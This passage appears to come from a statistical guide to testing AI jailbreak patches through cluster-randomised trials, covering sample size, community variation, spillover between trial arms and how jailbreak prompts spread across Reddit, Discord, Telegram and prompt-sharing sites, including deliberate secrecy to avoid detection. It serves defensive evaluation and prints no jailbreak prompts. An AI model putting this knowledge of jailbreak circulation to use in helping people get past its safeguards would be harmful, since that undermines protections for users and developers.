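The jailbreaks that worry companies most may succeed for very few users. Suppose 50 users per 100,000 succeed in the control arm and 25 per 100,000 in the patched arm. The company measures 10,000 users in each community and expects communities to differ more than in the earlier example, with a k of 0.5. In the brackets, the chance variation is 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ and the variation between communities is 7.8 × 10⁻⁸. The squared difference between the two success rates is 6.25 × 10⁻⁸. The formula gives 20.2, so the company needs 21 communities per arm.

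That is only 50% more than in the first example, even though successes are 200 times rarer in the control arm, because this patch halves the success rate and the communities are much larger. But each arm now has 210,000 users, and the comparison depends on about 105 successes in the control arm and 52 in the patched arm. When the outcome is rare, increasing the size of communities also keeps reducing the number needed up to a larger size. With 1,000 users per community the company would need 105 communities per arm, and with 100,000 it would need 12.

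In this example the correlation ρ is only about 0.000125 in the control arm, but with 10,000 users per community it gives a design effect of 2.25. A planner who rounded ρ to zero would run a trial less than half the necessary size. Rutterford and colleagues recommend ρ for yes-or-no outcomes unless the outcome is very rare. Many serious jailbreaks are very rare, so k is the safer number to plan with here.

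A guess of 0.5 for k may be too low. Barrett and colleagues state that k is unlikely to exceed 0.5, but Biggs, Challenger and colleagues (2025), in *Characterisation of between-cluster heterogeneity in malaria cluster randomised trials*, collected data from 24 trials and found a median k of 0.46 for the share of people infected at the time of a survey and 0.91 for the rate of new cases. For survey results, k also rose as malaria became rarer, from about 0.26 where 60% of people were infected to 0.60 where 20% were. Like malaria, jailbreaks are passed on within communities, so a rare jailbreak is probably spread unevenly too. With a k of 1, the trial of the rare jailbreak needs 50 communities per arm instead of 21.

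### What happens when the company guesses wrong

A company has to choose k or ρ before the trial, and the calculated sample size can be very sensitive to the choice. The next table returns to the first example, with success rates of 10% and 7%. Its last column gives the power of a trial with 14 communities per arm, the number the company would use if it expected a k of 0.25.

| True k | ρ in the control arm | Communities per arm for 80% power | Power with 14 per arm |
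|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.003 | 9 | 96% |
| 0.25 | 0.007 | 14 | 81% |
| 0.35 | 0.014 | 22 | 61% |
| 0.50 | 0.028 | 38 | 38% |

In *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, Guittet, Giraudeau and Ravaud (2005) calculated the real power of trials designed for 80% power when ρ was higher than planned. When the planned ρ was 0.005 and the true ρ was 0.01, the power to detect an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation fell to 70.8% with 5 clusters per arm but only to 77.7% with 20.

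An error in ρ affects the trial with few clusters more because its clusters are larger. To reach 80% power under the assumed ρ, that trial needs about 67 people in each of its 5 clusters, while the other needs about 13 in each of 20. The error is multiplied by the cluster size, so it changes the design effect about five times as much in the trial with larger clusters. Using many smaller communities therefore makes the trial less sensitive to a wrong guess of ρ and requires fewer users in total.

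A wrong guess at ρ can also make 80% power impossible to reach. Guittet and colleagues found that, to detect an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation with 15 clusters per arm, a trial needs 25 people per cluster if ρ is 0.02 and 98 if it is 0.05. If ρ is 0.10, no cluster size is enough, and the trial needs more clusters. With 5 clusters per arm, 80% power is impossible once ρ exceeds 0.019, or 0.079 if the effect is twice as large. These calculations are for outcomes measured on a continuous scale, but they cite simulations in which yes-or-no outcomes gave the same power to within a percentage point. The limits on ρ are, if anything, too high for the patch trial, because the drop from 10% to 7% is only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

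Biggs and colleagues compared the planned and observed k in the malaria trials and found that the planned value was too low in 29 of 40 surveys and in 11 of 19 yearly measurements of new cases. About half of the trials had less than 80% power from the start. By contrast, *Inadequate reporting of sample size calculations in cluster randomised trials* found that planners had usually overestimated ρ, but only 20 of the 166 trials it reviewed reported both the planned and the observed values. That sample is small and probably makes planners look more accurate than they are, since those whose guess held up have more reason to publish it. The malaria trials also seem closer to the patch trial, because they too measure something that spreads.

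Unlike most medical researchers, the company already holds logs for the communities it plans to randomise. It can grade a sample of last month's exchanges and work out each community's success rate. The standard deviation of these rates, divided by their mean, will overstate k, because chance makes the observed rates differ even where the true rates are the same. Biggs and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the variance that chance would produce. In the first example, the control communities' observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 3.04 percentage points, which gives a variance of 9.25. Subtracting the 3 due to chance leaves 6.25, which is the square of 2.5 points. That is a quarter of the 10% average, so k is 0.25. Without the subtraction, the company would have estimated k as 0.30.

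The correction is much less reliable for rare jailbreaks. A community with five expected successes will often have three or eight by chance, and in the rare example chance spreads the observed rates almost as widely as the real differences do. In *Intracluster correlation coefficients and coefficients of variation for perinatal outcomes*, Pagel, Prost and colleagues (2011) found the same problem when they simulated births in areas with identical true death rates, where the correct k was zero. Estimates of the variation were much less reliable for deaths of mothers, at 300 per 100,000 births, than for deaths of newborns, at 40 per 1,000. Larger areas improved the estimates more than additional areas did. A company planning a trial of a rare jailbreak should therefore pool several months of logs for each community before estimating k.

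Checking halfway through the trial gives only limited protection, because the estimate of ρ can still change considerably. Guittet and colleagues mention a trial on giving up smoking in pregnancy whose interim estimate of ρ was 0.012 and whose final one was 0.031. They recommend calculating power for a range of values during planning, and not running the trial if it would be badly underpowered across much of that range. For the patch trial, I would plan for 22 communities per arm, which is enough for a k of 0.35, rather than 14.

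### Unequal communities and matched pairs

The formula also assumes that all communities are the same size, but online communities vary widely in size. Rutterford and colleagues advise correcting for unequal sizes once their standard deviation exceeds 23% of the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, which is plausible for chat servers, the simplest correction, which weights communities by size, raises the number of communities the patch trial needs from 14 to about 22 per arm. An analysis that gives large communities less weight per user needs about 18. In the simulations in *The Effect of Cluster Size Variability on Statistical Power in Cluster-Randomized Trials*, the effect of unequal sizes on the number of clusters needed ranged from a 2% decrease to a 64% increase.

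A patch trial can avoid most of this loss by measuring a random 300 users in each community, whatever its size, while still giving the patch to every member of the patched communities. The trial then estimates the effect in the average community, which may differ from the effect on the average user if large communities respond differently to the patch.

Matching can reduce the number of communities the trial needs. The company pairs communities with similar past rates of misuse and patches one community in each pair, chosen at random. In the formula, k then measures only the variation within pairs, and the leading 1 becomes a 2. If matching halves the variance between communities, the patch trial needs 11 pairs instead of 14 communities per arm. If the paired communities turn out no more alike than random ones, it needs 15 pairs.

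The penalty arises because a paired analysis estimates the noise from only one difference per pair. Crespi (2016), in *Improved Designs for Cluster Randomized Trials*, therefore recommends matching only on characteristics that strongly predict the outcome. If one community in a pair shuts down, a paired analysis also loses the other. Groups of four similar communities, two of them patched, avoid that problem and are almost as efficient as pairs, according to the NIH guide.

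### What the formula takes for granted

All these numbers depend on the communities being independent, which they are not if jailbreaks cross between the arms.

To use the formula, the company must also assume an effect size in advance. If the patch lowers the success rate from 10% to 8% instead of 7%, a trial with 14 communities per arm has 44% power, and the company would need 32 per arm to restore 80% power. It should therefore plan for the smallest effect that would change its decision, bearing in mind that jailbreaks spreading between the arms can shrink the measured difference.

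Finally, the formula assumes that k is a fixed property of the communities and doesn't depend on how users come to succeed with a jailbreak. Biggs and colleagues found that k was rarely similar in the two arms of a malaria trial and changed over time even where nobody received the treatment. When a jailbreak spreads from user to user, k depends partly on where the jailbreak happens to take off, so a patch that makes take-off less likely changes k as well as the success rate.

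## Measuring how jailbreaks travel between communities

Two numbers measure how closely a trial's communities, and its two arms, are connected. Both count ties, where a tie is any link through which one user could pass a jailbreak to another. The outside share, b, is the average share of a user's ties that lead outside that user's community. The crossing share, γ, is the share of all ties that join a patched community to an unpatched one, and power generally falls as γ rises. Nobody seems to have published either number for people who share jailbreaks, so a company has to estimate them itself. Research on how jailbreaks have spread can help it decide where to look for ties.

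### How jailbreaks spread in 2023

The most detailed evidence, now three years old, comes from *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The paper sorted them into 131 groups with similar wording, which it called "jailbreak communities". These are groups of texts, not users, so a company could not randomise them.

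About 91% of families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these families appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger families appeared in seven sources, came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days on average. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread and rework a prompt once it has proved effective, while other prompts soon disappear. This pattern looks like take-off, although a family with more prompts also has more chances to appear in another source.

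Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once. Another 28 kept posting for more than 100 days and shared nine prompts each on average, about 18% of the collection. The busiest account posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days. Adding up the paper's counts for each source shows that at most 35 of the 803 accounts posted jailbreaks in more than one source. The number of people who did so is probably higher, since many use different names on different platforms. Readers who copied prompts from one place to another may also account for much of the spread. A company that looked only for the same account in two places would miss most of this spread.

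Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites 23 days later on average. One family that began on Discord took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The delay was apparently deliberate, because people on Discord had asked others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

A company should not rely on the 23-day delay to keep most bypasses off public websites until a month-long trial is nearly over. The delay is an average for families that did reach websites, and the pattern was already changing in 2023. From September onwards, websites supplied about three-quarters or more of new prompts each month, and the two newest large families appeared only on one website, FlowGPT.

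The move to websites was probably smaller than these figures suggest. Piet and colleagues relabelled a version of the same collection and removed 1,036 of its 2,674 entries, all of them from FlowGPT. They did so because each was a story written to get explicit content from weakly protected models and could not be reused for other requests.

Piet and colleagues also charted the popularity of individual jailbreaks through 2023 and found that one after another rose to dominate the daily samples. However, about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks were reconstructed from website votes, as random draws from just 76 on JailbreakChat. Half of the draws simulate novices, who mostly pick whatever has the most net votes, and half simulate experienced users, who pick whatever is gaining votes fastest. The researchers also ignored a jailbreak's votes before its peak day, which makes each rise look more sudden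 than it was. The pattern is plausible, but it reflects the jailbreaks people voted for, which may differ from those they used.

### Where jailbreaks circulated by 2026

The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members in 2023 and more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb. The ban notice cited a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. Displaced members moved to Discord servers, and some took their prompts to decentralised platforms. At about the same time, X announced new terms that forbid jailbreaking from January 2026.

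A ban like this could badly damage a trial. The patch is attached to the account, so if a platform closes a patched community in the third week, its members take the patch with them into other communities, many of them unpatched. Any ties the company counted before the trial would then be out of date. Bans also push people from public forums to places where outsiders see less.

Jailbreakers now seem to use different platforms for different purposes. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes a study by Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats. The study found that people discover techniques on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. They use X for promotion, and posts there often link to Discord, though Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the study, called this last point "more a subjective interpretation than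 a data one". *PrompTrend*, which collected its data before the Reddit ban, also describes joint testing on Discord and publicity on X. It adds that people share early techniques on Reddit and store those that worked on GitHub.

If this is right, two Discord servers can be linked without sharing any members. A seller on Telegram might supply people on both, or members of one might read a public GitHub repository of techniques collected from the other. Some of these routes may be slow. According to Open Measures' *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms*, online threats have often developed for months on fringe platforms before anyone detects them on a major one. The company sells monitoring of fringe platforms and was writing about threats in general, but the Discord family that took 109 days to reach websites is consistent with its claim.

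### Finding ties and weighting them

To estimate b and γ, a company first has to decide what counts as a tie. It has three practical options.

| Evidence of a tie | What the company looks for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared membership | Two users who belong to the same server or forum | Many members never read or post anything |
| Reposts | A message in one community that copies or links to a message in another | Private messages do not appear |
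| Near-identical prompts | Users who send the model almost the same jailbreak | Both may have copied it from a website |

The company can search for near-identical prompts in its own logs. The other two require data from the chat platforms and a way to match chat accounts to the company's own accounts. This raises privacy questions and may limit the company to users who have agreed to link their accounts.

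Ties from shared membership need weights, because a server with 10,000 members creates about 50 million of them, which would otherwise outweigh everything else. A simple rule gives each tie on a server with n members a weight of 1/(n − 1), so that each member's ties on that server add up to 1, whatever the server's size.

Take two chat servers with 1,000 members each, of whom 100 belong to both. Each account can have only one assignment, so the company counts 50 of the 100 in each community, which leaves 950 users in each. A user who belongs only to the first server has about 5% of their ties outside, to the 50 fellow members who count towards the second community. A user who belongs to both and is equally active on them has 5% of their ties outside on the first server and 95% on the second, or 50% on average. The outside share is then

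b = (900 × 5% + 50 × 50%) / 950 = 7.4%

If members of both servers do four-fifths of their reading on the server where the company counts them, their own outside share falls from 50% to 23%, and b falls to 5.9%. The company should therefore weight by activity if it can.

Shen and colleagues' method is a starting point for matching near-identical prompts. They scored the similarity of every pair of prompts by how many characters must change to turn one into the other, linked pairs that scored above 0.5, and used a standard algorithm to find groups in the resulting network. This took about a million comparisons for 1,405 prompts, and a company's logs are far larger. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed jailbreak attempts across more than 2 million real conversations, from jailbreaking communities as well as general chatbots, so work on that scale is feasible. But comparing every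 pair among 2 million texts would take about 2 trillion comparisons, so the company would have to sort the texts into rough bins first and compare only those in the same bin.

A match on a rare text is much better evidence of a tie than a match on a famous one. If only 20 people have ever sent a particular jailbreak, two senders in different communities are likely to be linked in some way, but if 20,000 people have sent it, the match is almost no evidence of a link. A single jailbreak can dominate for weeks, so an unweighted count would mostly reflect whichever one was popular at the time. The weighting rule for servers also works here, so each pair among a text's m users gets a weight of 1/(m − 1). Two users whose prompts contain the same unusual typing mistake probably got the text from the same place. Epidemiologists use mutations in a similar way to work out who infected whom.

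### Counting the crossings

Once it has weighted the ties, the company adds them up within and between communities. The next table does this for four hypothetical communities.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 120 | 40 | 20 |
| B | | 240 | 30 | 30 |
| C | | | 200 | 60 |
| D | | | | 160 |

Of the 1,200 ties, 300 (25%) join different communities. The number that cross between the arms depends on which communities the company patches. If it patches A and B, the crossing ties are 40 + 20 + 30 + 30 = 120, and γ is 0.10. If it patches A and C, 230 ties cross and γ is 0.19. If it patches A and D, 250 ties cross and γ is 0.21. Swapping the two arms does not change γ, so these are the only possible values, and they average 0.167.

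That average is two-thirds of 25%, because any two of the four communities are in different arms in two of the three splits. With c communities in each arm, the fraction is c/(2c − 1). For 14 per arm it is 14/27, or 0.52, so γ is about half of b in any trial of reasonable size.

This shortcut can fail when a planner matches similar communities in pairs and splits each pair between the arms. Communities that share many members probably also have similar rates of misuse, so matching may put closely linked communities in opposite arms. In the example, matching A with B rules out the assignment with the fewest crossings.

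The shortcut can also fail when a few people have far more ties than everyone else, because b is an average over users while γ is a share of ties. Suppose nine users have 10 ties each, all inside their own community, and a tenth user has 100 ties, 90 of them outside. The average outside share, b, is only 9%, yet 90 of the 190 ties (47%) lead outside. The 28 persistent accounts in 2023 suggest that such people exist among jailbreakers. Computing γ directly from the ties is safer than halving b.

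The company also has to decide how to handle users outside the trial's communities. If these users stay unpatched, they can pass jailbreaks to patched users just as the control arm can, so the company should treat them as another unpatched group and count the ties to them.

### A precedent from phone calls

Staples and colleagues applied the same procedure to three months of phone records from one mobile carrier, which covered 2.4 million customers and 19.6 million ties between them, or about 16 ties per person. They grouped 3,806 zip codes into blocks of neighbouring codes, paired the blocks and randomly assigned one block in each pair to an imaginary treatment. They then calculated the share of ties that crossed between the arms. For each of several numbers of blocks, they repeated the assignment 200 times to obtain an average γ and a range around it.

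The crossing share, γ, was substantial in every division of the country tested, and it rose as the blocks became smaller, up to a maximum of 0.45. If people had called one another regardless of where they lived, γ would have been about 0.5. At 0.45, roughly nine in ten ties must have led outside the caller's own block. This complicates planning a patch trial, because the standard way to gain power when communities are independent is to use many small ones.

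The estimate also depended on how ties were weighted. When Staples and colleagues weighted each tie by its number of calls, γ was lower, since people call contacts outside their area less often. It is unclear which version suits jailbreaks. One message is enough to pass on a jailbreak, which favours counting every tie equally. But someone who can't get a jailbreak to work will probably ask the people they talk to most, which favours weighting ties by amount of contact. A company should calculate both estimates and treat the gap between them as part of its uncertainty.

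To repeat the exercise, the company would replace zip codes with chat servers and forums, and calls with the ties it has found. It should use the assignment procedure planned for the trial, including any matching. After the real assignment, it can calculate γ for the communities it patched. In a small trial, this value could differ a good deal from the average.

### Correcting for ties the company cannot see

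The phone records left out calls to customers of other carriers. This problem is worse for a company that studies jailbreaks. The security company Bitsight found jailbreak activity in direct messages and Telegram channels, among other places, between July 2025 and July 2026 (Stevens, *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*). Bitsight also saw users move beyond fixed prompts, so a search for near-identical texts will miss some of what they share.

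Ties between communities are probably harder to see than ties within them, because members of one server talk to each other there, while friends in different communities are more likely to use private messages. If so, a raw count will underestimate b.

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. The company can estimate the total number of ties in the same way, by finding ties with two independent methods and seeing what share of those found by the second were also found by the first.

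| Ties | Found through reposts | Found through matching prompts | Found both ways | Found at all | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within communities | 500 | 450 | 300 | 650 | 750 |
| Between communities | 60 | 50 | 12 | 98 | 250 |

Matching prompts revealed 50 ties between communities, of which reposts had also revealed 12, or 24%. Reposts revealed 60 ties between communities in all. If those are 24% of all such ties, the total is 60/0.24 = 250. The same calculation gives 750 ties within communities. Ties between communities are therefore an estimated 25% of all ties (250/1,000), compared with 13% of the ties found by either method (98/748). With 14 communities per arm, this correction raises the expected γ from 0.07 to 0.13.

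Even the corrected figure is probably too low. The method assumes that the two ways of finding ties are independent, but people who repost a lot in public are also likely to send widely shared prompts. It also assumes that every tie has some chance of appearing on both lists, but a tie between two friends who trade jailbreaks only by direct message and reword them each time will appear on neither.

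To check its estimate, the company could give a harmless but distinctive prompt, such as an unusual way to lay out a travel plan, to a few randomly chosen communities and watch its logs to see where else people start to use it. This would pick up every route, including private ones. But people may share a travel plan more or less freely than a jailbreak. Members of the secretive Discord family tried to keep their prompts off public platforms, and people would have no reason to do that with a travel plan. On the other hand, Discord accounts in the 2023 data posted slightly more jailbreaks each than ordinary prompts (2.6 against 2.2).

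Planning therefore requires more than one value of γ. A company like the one in the example might use 0.07 as its lowest value and 0.13 as its middle value, and choose a high value based on how much it thinks people share jailbreaks in private.

### Why a public website defeats the count

All of these methods measure links between particular users, but a public website has readers in every community. If the company counts any two readers of the same site as tied, then with 28 communities of equal size, about 96% of those ties lead outside a user's own community, and γ for them is about 0.5 whatever the assignment. If the company leaves the site out, it assumes that no jailbreaks spread that way. Neither choice measures how many people get their jailbreaks from the site.

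It is better to estimate that share directly. For each user's first use of a jailbreak, the company can check whether the text was already on a public site and whether any of the user's contacts had already sent it. Suppose that, out of 1,000 first uses, the text had circulated only among the user's contacts in 450 cases, only on a website in 200, and in both places in 350. Websites then account for at least 20% of first uses and at most 55%. If w is this share, and people in the two arms contribute equally to the sites, a rough overall figure is

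γ overall = (1 − w) × γ from direct ties + w × ½

If γ from direct ties is 0.13, the overall figure is 0.20 when w is 20% and 0.33 when w is 55%. Even the lower value is about 50% larger than the estimate from direct ties alone.

This calculation exaggerates the problem if many of the jailbreaks on the public sites would have appeared without the patch, because those only add noise. To estimate how many depend on patching, the company can check what share of the jailbreaks that appeared on public sites after an earlier patch were reworked versions of the one it had blocked. *PrompTrend* notes that new variants often appear within days of a patch.

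Old jailbreaks can still cause interference if the site ranks them by votes, as JailbreakChat did. In a trial, patched users would vote against the jailbreaks that the patch blocks. Those jailbreaks would fall in the ranking for everyone, so fewer people in the control arm would find them. Votes from the control arm would also keep them ranked higher than they would be after a full launch, so more patched users would try them.

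A company can reduce direct ties between the arms by choosing its communities carefully, but users in both arms will still be able to read the same public sites. The company can monitor the main sites and record when each new jailbreak appears, so that its analysts know when it became available to users in both arms.

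## How spread between communities changes power

The hypothetical trial needs 14 communities per arm to detect a drop in the share of successful users from 10% to 7% if jailbreaks stay in the communities where they start. When jailbreaks cross between the arms, the measured difference usually shrinks, and the number of communities needed rises steeply. Spread also makes results vary more between communities, because a jailbreak may spread widely in one and die out in another. But spread can also increase power, because the effect of a patch that slows a jailbreak can build up as the jailbreak passes from user to user.

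### Dilution

Suppose a user's chance of success depends on what their contacts pass on, averaged over all their ties. With two equal arms, users in each arm have on average a share γ of their ties in the other. If γ is 0.25, three-quarters of a control user's ties lead to unpatched people, who alone would produce a success rate of 10%, and a quarter lead to patched people, who would produce 7%. The control rate is then 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 7%, or 9.25%. In the patched arm the same calculation gives 7.75%. The difference has halved, from 3 percentage points to 1.5. In general,

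measured difference = (1 − 2γ) × difference without crossing

Carnegie, Wang and De Gruttola (2014), in *Estimation of the Overall Treatment Effect in the Presence of Interference*, derived this rule from an epidemic model. In their model, the rate of new infections in a cluster is a sum of contributions from all clusters, each depending on its share of the first cluster's contacts and how infectious its members are. Comparing the arms gives the effect multiplied by the difference between the share of contacts within the same arm and the share with the opposite arm. For equal arms, this multiplier is (1 − γ) − γ, or 1 − 2γ. They were preparing for an HIV prevention trial in Botswana, where they expected many sexual relationships to cross community lines.

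The sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of communities needed. The next table shows the number needed at the diluted rates, with k, the variation between communities, kept at 0.25.

| γ | Control rate | Patched rate | Communities per arm for 80% power | Power with 14 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00% | 7.00% | 14 | 81% |
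| 0.10 | 9.70% | 7.30% | 21 | 63% |
| 0.25 | 9.25% | 7.75% | 51 | 30% |
| 0.45 | 8.65% | 8.35% | about 1,240 | 6% |

In the last row, the trial would detect the patch barely more often than it would wrongly conclude that a useless patch works. The highest γ estimated from the phone records was 0.45. The example company's middle estimate from direct ties was 0.13, which requires 24 communities per arm. Including public websites raised that estimate to between 0.20 and 0.33, which requires between 36 and 109 communities per arm.

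The trial needs even more communities if k is higher than assumed. At a k of 0.35 instead of 0.25, it needs 22 communities per arm without crossing, 33 when γ is 0.10 and 82 when γ is 0.25.

Smith, Felber and colleagues (2026), in *A diffusion model for mosquito control trials with spillover*, used the same approach for trials in which mosquitoes fly between treated and untreated areas. They calculated how far this movement would shrink the measured effect and put the smaller effect into a standard power formula. For a planned trial in Abidjan, with 40 clusters in about 2.5 square kilometres, they found adequate power to detect a true reduction of 40% or more, even with considerable spillover. They concluded that having enough clusters matters most, even if each provides little data. A company can follow that advice only if it finds more communities, because splitting the ones it has would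 turn some of their internal ties into crossing ties and raise γ.

### Why the rule is only an approximation

The rule assumes that the patch affects users only through their contacts. This is too pessimistic for most patches, which also block attempts by the users who have them, wherever the jailbreak came from. In the earlier example in which half of every community had the patch, γ was about one half, so the rule would predict no difference. The actual difference was 30 successes per 1,000 users, half of the global effect.

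If half of the effect is direct in this sense, only the other half shrinks, and the measured difference is (1 − γ) times the true one. The trial then needs 24 communities per arm instead of 51 when γ is 0.25, and 43 instead of about 1,240 when γ is 0.45. The direct share of the effect therefore matters a great deal when crossing is heavy. The company can roughly estimate this share from its cheaper tests, which measure how well the patch blocks attempts when nothing else changes.

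Vaccine research has found the same contrast. Riggs and Koopman (2005), in *Maximizing statistical power in group-randomized vaccine trials*, modelled an infection in groups of 12, the size they used for day-care centres. Without a vaccine, 40% of people were infected at any given time. One vaccine halved people's chance of catching the infection, and another halved their chance of passing it on. The table gives the power of a trial with four groups.

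| Share of infections from outside the group | Vaccine that reduces catching | Vaccine that reduces passing on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 70% |
| 50% | 82% | 22% |
| 90% | 74% | 7% |

A vaccine that only stops people passing an infection on does little for a group whose infections come from elsewhere. Most patches probably give users some direct protection and also reduce spread, since a user whose jailbreak fails doesn't get the harmful answer and has little to recommend to others. Outside spread would weaken the measured effect less in a patch trial than in this model, where vaccinating a group did not shrink the source of infection outside it. In a patch trial, about half of the ties that leave a patched community lead to other patched communities, where the patch also reduces spread.

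Correcting the results for crossing doesn't restore the lost power. A company that knows γ can divide the measured difference by 1 − 2γ to estimate what the effect would be without crossing. But Carnegie and colleagues point out that the standard error grows in the same proportion, so the correction can't make a non-significant result significant. In their simulations with 20 pairs of clusters, the correction recovered the size of the effect but added no power.

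Adjusting for users' past behaviour has a similar limit. It can reduce noise, but spillover has already altered the outcomes being analysed. *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026) tested several adjustments on simulated data from online marketplaces. At the strongest spillover tested, where the true effect was +20, the unadjusted estimate was 8.3 too low, and the estimate from one of the more elaborate adjustments was still 7.8 too low.

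### A simulated trial with crossing ties

The approximation leaves out chance, the shape of the network and the order in which people reach one another. Staples and colleagues included all three in simulated trials with 20 pairs of clusters, each cluster containing 300 people with an average of four ties. One cluster in each pair received a treatment that lowered the probability of an infected person passing on the infection at each contact from 0.30 to 0.25.

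They built the clusters from three kinds of network. In the first, ties formed at random, so most people had a similar number. In the second, a few people, called hubs, had far more ties than everyone else. In the third, each cluster contained ten smaller groups, and nine-tenths of ties stayed inside a group. To create ties between clusters, the researchers removed one tie from each cluster in a pair, joined the four loose ends across the pair, and repeated this until the share of ties between clusters reached the chosen γ. This left each person's number of ties unchanged.

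The infection started with 1% of people, and infected people contacted either one neighbour at a time or all their neighbours at once. Each pair's outbreak stopped when 10% of its members were infected. The researchers repeated the trial thousands of times and counted how often it detected the treatment's effect.

The table compares their results with a prediction from the dilution rule. The prediction starts from the simulation's 86% power without crossing and multiplies the effect by 1 − 2γ. The one-at-a-time column is for the network of smaller groups, but the other networks gave similar results.

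| γ | Predicted by 1 − 2γ | One contact at a time | All at once, random ties | All at once, smaller groups | All at once, hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 86% | 87% | 87% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 70% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 40% | 52% | 44% | 38% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 19% | 28% | 27% | 24% |

The rule does well here, except on the network with hubs. It helps that the rule and the simulation both assume the treatment works only by reducing transmission, so it has no direct effect that could remain despite mixing between communities. Analysing the time of each infection as well as the final counts made little difference.

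Staples and colleagues also calculated power with the Hayes and Bennett formula, which gave 14 communities per arm. Without crossing, the formula underestimated the power of the simulated trials for most networks. With moderate or heavy crossing, it greatly overestimated power, because its prediction stayed the same while the power of the simulated trials fell.

A planner could not have detected this loss of power by checking the intracluster correlation. Staples and colleagues found that the correlation fell as crossing increased when infected people contacted one neighbour at a time. A planner who put the lower correlation into the formula would conclude that the trial had gained power, when it had lost most of it. Crossing makes all the communities more alike, so it also shrinks the difference between patched and unpatched ones. A company that estimates k from last month's logs should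 therefore treat a low value with some suspicion if its communities are closely connected.

Hubs reduced power only when they could reach all their contacts at once. The infection usually missed them, but when it reached one, it spread to many people in a single step. This caused a few large outbreaks, which could happen in either arm whether or not the treatment worked. When infected people could contact only one neighbour at a time, hubs spread the infection no faster than anyone else, and power did not depend on the network.

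A public post matches the case that lost power, because all the author's followers can read it at once. Private messages that help one person at a time are closer to the other case. If most jailbreaks spread through posts by a few prominent members, like the 28 persistent accounts of 2023, a company should expect less power than the formula predicts, even if γ is zero. It would need about twice as many pairs to raise power from 57% back to 86%.

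The simulation's gain in power from larger clusters probably does not carry over to the patch trial. When people contacted one neighbour at a time and γ was 0.2, increasing the cluster size from 300 to 1,000 people raised power from 40% to 87%. In the patch trial, adding users to each community soon stops increasing power. The simulated clusters had few of the lasting differences that limit a trial in real communities, because they all had the same underlying transmission rates and every outbreak stopped at the same size.

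### When a jailbreak takes off in some communities and not others

Even if no jailbreak crosses between communities, spread within them can leave the trial badly underpowered. In the running example, true success rates range from roughly 5% to 15% across control communities. Suppose instead that a single jailbreak accounts for all the successes. It reaches half the users in 20% of control communities and in 14% of patched ones, and nobody elsewhere. The average rates are still 10% and 7%, but the trial now needs about 610 communities per arm instead of 14.

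This is because each community has become almost a single yes-or-no observation. Once the company knows whether the jailbreak took off in a community, measuring more of its users adds almost no information. Measuring only 10 users per community instead of 300 would raise the number of communities needed by only about an eighth, to roughly 690 per arm. The test is in effect comparing take-off in 20% of communities with take-off in 14%, which needs about as many communities as comparing the same two rates among individuals would need people.

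This change raises k in the formula from 0.25 to 2.0 for the control arm, because the control communities' rates now have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points around a mean of 10%. In the patched arm, k is about 2.5, because a patch that makes take-off rarer also makes the communities' rates vary more relative to their mean. With 14 communities per arm, the company would expect about three take-offs in the control arm and two in the patched arm, and power would be about 7%.

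The trial needs many communities even when the patch is strong. It would need about 200 per arm to detect a patch that halved the number of take-offs, from 20% of communities to 10%, and about 45 per arm to detect one that prevented nine take-offs in ten.

The example is deliberately extreme, since many jailbreaks usually circulate at once. Suppose there are ten, each of which takes off independently in 20% of control communities and 14% of patched ones, but reaches only 5% of users in those communities. If no user succeeds with more than one, the average rates are again 10% and 7%. Within each community, jailbreaks that take off are now partly offset by others that don't, so k in the control arm falls to about 0.6 and the trial needs about 67 communities per arm. A trial that followed only one technique would depend much more on chance, which is another reason to count harmful answers from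 any jailbreak.

However, ten jailbreaks that spread through the same prominent member would not take off independently. A community with such a member might get most of them and a community without one might get none, so the result would be closer to the first example than to the second.

Take-off also makes k hard to estimate in advance. If large outbreaks are rare, last month's logs may not contain one, and the communities will then look more alike than they are. Halloran and colleagues warn that random events in transmission can give a village or hospital far more or far fewer cases than the average for its arm, and that standard calculations don't account for this because they treat people's outcomes as independent. A company should search a year or more of logs for months in which a jailbreak took off, and calculate k separately for those months and the quiet ones.

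### When spreading makes the effect larger

Spreading can also increase power. In a large community, each user who learns a technique might pass it on to 1.5 others on average while few others know it. Several users know the technique at the start, so it does not die out by chance. As it spreads, more of the people who hear of it already know it, and eventually it stops spreading.

The share of users it reaches, z, follows from a short argument. If a share z learns the technique and each of them tells R people chosen at random, then the average user hears of it R × z times. Some users hear of it several times and others never do. When people choose whom to tell at random, the share who never hear of it is e^(−Rz), where e is about 2.718. The share it reaches must therefore satisfy

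z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

For an R of 1.5, the solution is 58%. If the patch reduces R by a fifth, to 1.2, the solution falls to 31%. Reducing spread by a fifth at each step cuts the final reach by almost half, because users who don't learn the technique cannot pass it on.

A planner who knew only the effect at each step might expect the final reach to fall by a fifth too, from 58% to 47%. With 300 measured users per community and a k of 0.25, the formula would then give 23 communities per arm. The true difference is much larger, so 5 would be enough. An estimate based only on how often the patch blocks an attempt can therefore understate power as well as overstate it.

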